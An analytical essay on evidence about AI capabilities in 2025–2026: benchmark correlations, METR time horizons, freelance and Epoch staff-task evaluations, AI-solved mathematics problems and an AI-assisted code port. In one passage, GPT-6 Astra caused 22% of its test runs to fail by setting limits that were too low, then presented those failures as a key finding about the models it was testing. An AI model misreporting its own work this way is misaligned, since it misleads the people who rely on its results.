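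Training data is the hardest explanation to test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs success on many tasks, and improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers collect data and train for each one separately. Scores would rise together in both worlds, so correlations alone cannot show which one is real.

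The difference matters for the argument that people do the hard part. In the contingent world, a developer would need more human preparation for every gain, much as Brooks and Roitblat would expect. A model in the deep world would also improve at tasks nobody had prepared it for, as Sutton's account suggests.

Epoch has some evidence for each. One main dimension captured about half of the variation in its scores. A second, much smaller one, which Epoch called "Claudiness", separated Claude models from the rest. Those models were strong at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and the benefit apparently did not spread to everything else, which fits the contingent world.

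Two results, however, suggest that skills transfer beyond the exact tasks in training. Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that models had improved at puzzles from a game it has not named, although developers seem unlikely to have trained them on that game. Models also did nearly as well at writing large programs in little-used programming languages as in popular ones. Epoch still considers the cause of the correlations an open question.

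Shared test format explains less of the agreement among capability benchmarks. Epoch's main dimension gives similar weight to multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics, code editing and games, which have no single answer format in common.

Within one benchmark, though, a common pattern in scores can come from a quirk of the answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined a simple deduction task from bAbI, in which a model reads statements such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf" and has to say what Emily fears. The questions fell into three groups according to which models got them right. All the questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" were in another. Models seem to have differed partly in which animal they preferred to name, which an average score would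 not show.

MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, did better in the same analysis. Its questions grouped more by the kind of thinking they required than by school subject. Scores on the group that required multi-step formal calculation also correlated with scores on separate tests of science and Olympiad mathematics. The researchers named these groups by revising labels generated by GPT-5, so the names are tentative.

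The correlations count most strongly against the idea that gains come mainly from fitting models to particular tests. They are much weaker evidence about simplifications that nearly all the tests share, such as having people choose and state the problem. These tests would barely measure differences in models' ability to choose or formulate problems, however closely their rankings agreed. The common factor could be a broad ability to solve problems that people have set.

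## Paid work and open problems that were not designed as tests

Paid jobs and open research problems come closer than benchmarks to being tasks that nobody has prepared for a machine. In 2026, AI models helped settle some of the most famous questions in mathematics, but none could do a research organisation's everyday work to the standard it expects of its employees.

### Ability measured in hours of human work

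To calculate METR's time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on most of 170 programming and machine learning tasks (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). One task, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Another, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers find it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

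chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ln horizon − ln task length)))

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, meaning it succeeded on about half of the tasks that take a person that long. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon, which for o3 would be 22 minutes. So o3 could not reliably do everything a person does in under two hours. The success curve is symmetrical around the horizon, so o3 should also succeed on about 20% of tasks five times as long as its horizon, or roughly nine hours.

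The human times also depend on who does the work. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At that ratio, a job that takes a contractor 110 minutes might take a maintainer 6 to 22 minutes. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from then until 2025. Some of these doublings were easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

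### Messier tasks

A program scored all of METR's tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be scored this way. In reinforcement learning, a model practises by trial and error and gets a reward when it succeeds, so developers need a quick and reliable way to recognise success, which much paid work doesn't provide.

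Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. Tidiness therefore raised the models' scores at any given time but doesn't explain why the scores kept rising.

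The researchers also read 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by the later model o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only two. That improvement is hard to attribute to the task designers, since both models faced the same tasks. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4, partly because the tasks it still failed were harder.

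Even the messiest of these tasks had an automatic grader, so the comparison could not show what happens without one. METR has since added tasks that depend more on judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026).

Progress sped up on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If o3's 110-minute horizon in April 2025 had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about ten hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 came out. At the faster pace that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2024 models, it would have reached about 21 hours. The comparison is rough because the new task set includes much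 longer tasks, and METR estimated how long people would need for them.

Models did poorly on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Claude model, but limited that claim to "verifiable tasks".

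Designing an evaluation is close to what Brooks and Roitblat consider the hard part of a problem, because the designer has to decide what to measure, which items would reveal it and what should count as success. The failure of every AI-designed evaluation is therefore some of the most direct evidence for their view, although rating evaluations only as "useful" or "not useful" can't show any improvement that falls short of useful.

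### Freelance projects and Epoch's own work

The Remote Labor Index (2025) consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, all of which people had already completed for pay. The best AI agent succeeded on six of them (2.5%), and GPT-5 succeeded on four (1.7%). These figures come from a reader's comment under *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In 45.6% of the failures the work was below a professional standard, and in another 35.7% it was incomplete or malformed.

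GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so these results describe AI in 2025. The same models were already doing very well on many benchmarks then. Freelance projects also involve some human preparation, since a client has decided what to order and described it, but the freelancer still has to do most of the work after that.

Epoch AI more recently tested models on its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather background information and use tools, and Epoch graded the results against a list of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

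In the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. Astra allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark's designers would normally have set a sensible limit beforehand. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it included too much information for readers to absorb, despite having many examples to follow.

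In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met Epoch's employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are nearly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ a good deal in how well they do a particular organisation's work.

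On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to review their drafts would not have fixed these weaknesses.

Epoch drops tasks that models have learned to do and keeps those they still fail, so "none on any task" understates what the models can do. It had removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on most first tries, and it now partly automates that step. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, though they fell short of an employee.

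The two rounds also suggest that benchmark gains carry over unevenly. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than Fable 5.1 had a few weeks earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra, although it ranks higher on the index. Any changes to the tasks or grading between rounds would weaken this comparison, and results from one organisation may not hold elsewhere.

### Famous problems solved in six months

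On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers from 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for one year was four.

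This ranking is useful because it reflects what mathematicians cared about before AI could help. A developer picking the problems could have chosen ones that suited its model. The ranking also makes it possible to check whether AI mainly finds counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, which a computer can sometimes find by searching. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

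Many of the other results came from OpenAI, which released 372 of them on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 results, 63% fully solve the problem, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Another 27% solve special cases. Of all the results, 42% have a complete, computer-checked proof in Lean.

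By OpenAI's account, people had little chance to guide the model through each problem. OpenAI says one AI agent produced almost every result from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). A typical result took about three hours of computing. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot check whether the other prompts contained hints.

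### What people supplied for one proof

One of OpenAI's results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which equals zero at certain points that determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip where a quantity called the real part is between 0 and 1. Under the Riemann hypothesis, they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region along the strip's edge.

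OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, the critical strip has none with a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip. It also implies that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8), which is about 10²¹ for x = 10²⁴. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to about 10¹².

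The table divides up the work, following the account by Leech and colleagues.

| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Asking where the zeros lie | Bernhard Riemann, in 1859 |
| Defining the zeta function in Lean's mathematical library | People, before this proof |
| Developing two methods of comparison that the proof uses | Earlier mathematicians |
| Making those methods work together, and inventing a new sieve (a way of filtering numbers) | The model |
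| Writing the 199-page proof | The model |
| Choosing the problem and the procedure for running the model | OpenAI |

The last row is the least certain. OpenAI says that it did not use its standard procedure for this result, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result took far more than three hours of computing. Staff may also have helped in other ways, though they could hardly have supplied the answer, because nobody knew it. The number theorist Frank Calegari remarked that nobody had imagined proving this result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

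Earlier mathematicians' methods were important in other proofs too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that seemed to him unrelated. The model had worked out where else to use an existing method, as mathematicians do when they build on each other's work.

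### A new representation

Roitblat argued that current models could not solve an insight problem with no known answer, because they could not find a new way to represent it. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a good counterexample.

The conjecture concerns the limits of approximate solutions. Suppose someone wants to divide a crowd into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. A known fast method always separates at least 88% as many pairs as the best possible division. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage, unless every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

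In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She reports that the model's proof uses a "completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction. In this field, a code is a way of writing down a possible solution so that a quick spot check can expose errors. Researchers already had several such codes, including the long code and the short code, but the model used none of the ones she expected.

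This kind of code is a representation, and no published proof contained the answer. Unless someone at OpenAI suggested the code, which seems unlikely, the model did what Roitblat said current models could not do. However, people had chosen the question and defined what would settle it.

Moshkovitz also found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it did not explain why it could use earlier work despite known obstacles. The model did much better at the part a computer could verify, the proof, which Lean had checked. No program had checked whether a person could follow the paper.

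Sometimes people contribute so much to a solution that nobody can say whether they or the AI solved the problem. Epoch AI keeps a list of open problems and counts one as solved by AI only if AI clearly contributed the core ideas. It refused to count one solution after an author said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between human and AI reasoning. Another author said that people had clearly made some of the most important decisions.

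People can also do valuable work on a question before they give it to a model. Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who sometimes stated them ambiguously. Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). For such problems, part of the formulating that Roitblat describes happened recently and is easy to overlook.

### Rewriting half a million lines

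AI has had a similar success in paid software work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude, supervised by one engineer, ported the original's roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, or almost 50,000 lines a day, while repairs in SWE-bench average 33 lines.

A port has an unusually complete specification, because the new program should do whatever the old one did. Anyone unsure how it should handle a strange input can run the old version and look. Existing tests that check only external behaviour can also run on both versions. Bun's developers had settled most questions about its features and behaviour long before Claude started.

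Sumner's port is therefore strong evidence that Claude can carry out a very long, well-defined job, but only weak evidence that it could have designed Bun. Code that matches the old program's behaviour may still be hard to maintain. In METR's review of much smaller repairs, maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

### Whether a clear goal and a reliable check are help

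The proofs and the port both have a clearly stated goal and a reliable way to check success. Epoch's graphics and METR's evaluations have neither, at least in a form that a program could use. A follower of Roitblat could say that people simplified the successful tasks by supplying the goal and the check.

People working on mathematical problems had the same advantages: a clear statement of the problem and a way to have proofs checked. Anyone who worked on the Riemann hypothesis after 1859 had both, and nobody succeeded for more than a century and a half. A clear statement therefore cannot explain why a problem was solved in 2026 rather than in 1950.

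A reliable check does help a machine more than it helps a person, because the machine can afford many more attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of proving a certain theorem each time it tries, and its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

If a model writes 50 proofs and only two or three are correct, a proof checker can identify a correct one to submit. Otherwise somebody has to search through all 50, which may all look plausible. A mathematician who needs a year for each attempt benefits much less from the same checker. Checks also help during training by supplying the rewards for reinforcement learning.

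A check can turn an unreliable ability into a reliable result, but it can't create the ability, because 50 attempts by a method with no chance of success would still produce nothing. The need for a check is better understood as a limit on where today's models are dependable than as a hidden simplification that accounts for their proofs.

The models' failures at Epoch are more informative because its employees meet the standard while also working from loosely stated goals, with no program to grade their drafts. But the employees know the organisation and what its readers like. Similar experience presumably helped METR's maintainers work many times faster than contractors. Some of what looks like poor judgement in a model may be a lack of background that an employee picks up over months.

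### Whether the gap is growing

In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's results on open-ended work did not surprise him. Faisal reports that OpenAI has found the same gap in its own data.

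There is good evidence that a gap exists, but much less that it is growing. To show growth, researchers would have to measure both kinds of task at two or more dates, and METR's judgement tasks are new.

Whether the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose models can finish checkable tasks that take people ten hours and open-ended tasks that take one hour. If both lengths double twice, they become 40 hours and four hours. The difference has grown from nine hours to 36, but the ratio is still ten to one. The 2025 messiness results fit this pattern, since models did worse on messier tasks but were improving at a similar rate.

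Those results are the most systematic evidence against a growing gap, although they are old and every task had an automatic grader. Epoch's staff tasks don't rely on automatic grading. Fable 5.2 gained 17 points on them, which suggests that performance on open-ended work can also improve quickly, but GPT-6.2 Astra's unchanged score suggests that it can stall even as benchmark results rise. Two rounds a few weeks apart are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

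Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, gives a more favourable account of open-ended tasks in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers and gave it almost no other instructions. It made a video with a twist ending, which he judged to be at the level of a human expert. His judgement of one video is weaker evidence than Epoch's item-by-item grading, but Mollick did not tell the model what would impress people. He still finds that AI falls well behind people in important areas, and says that these weaknesses have become harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.
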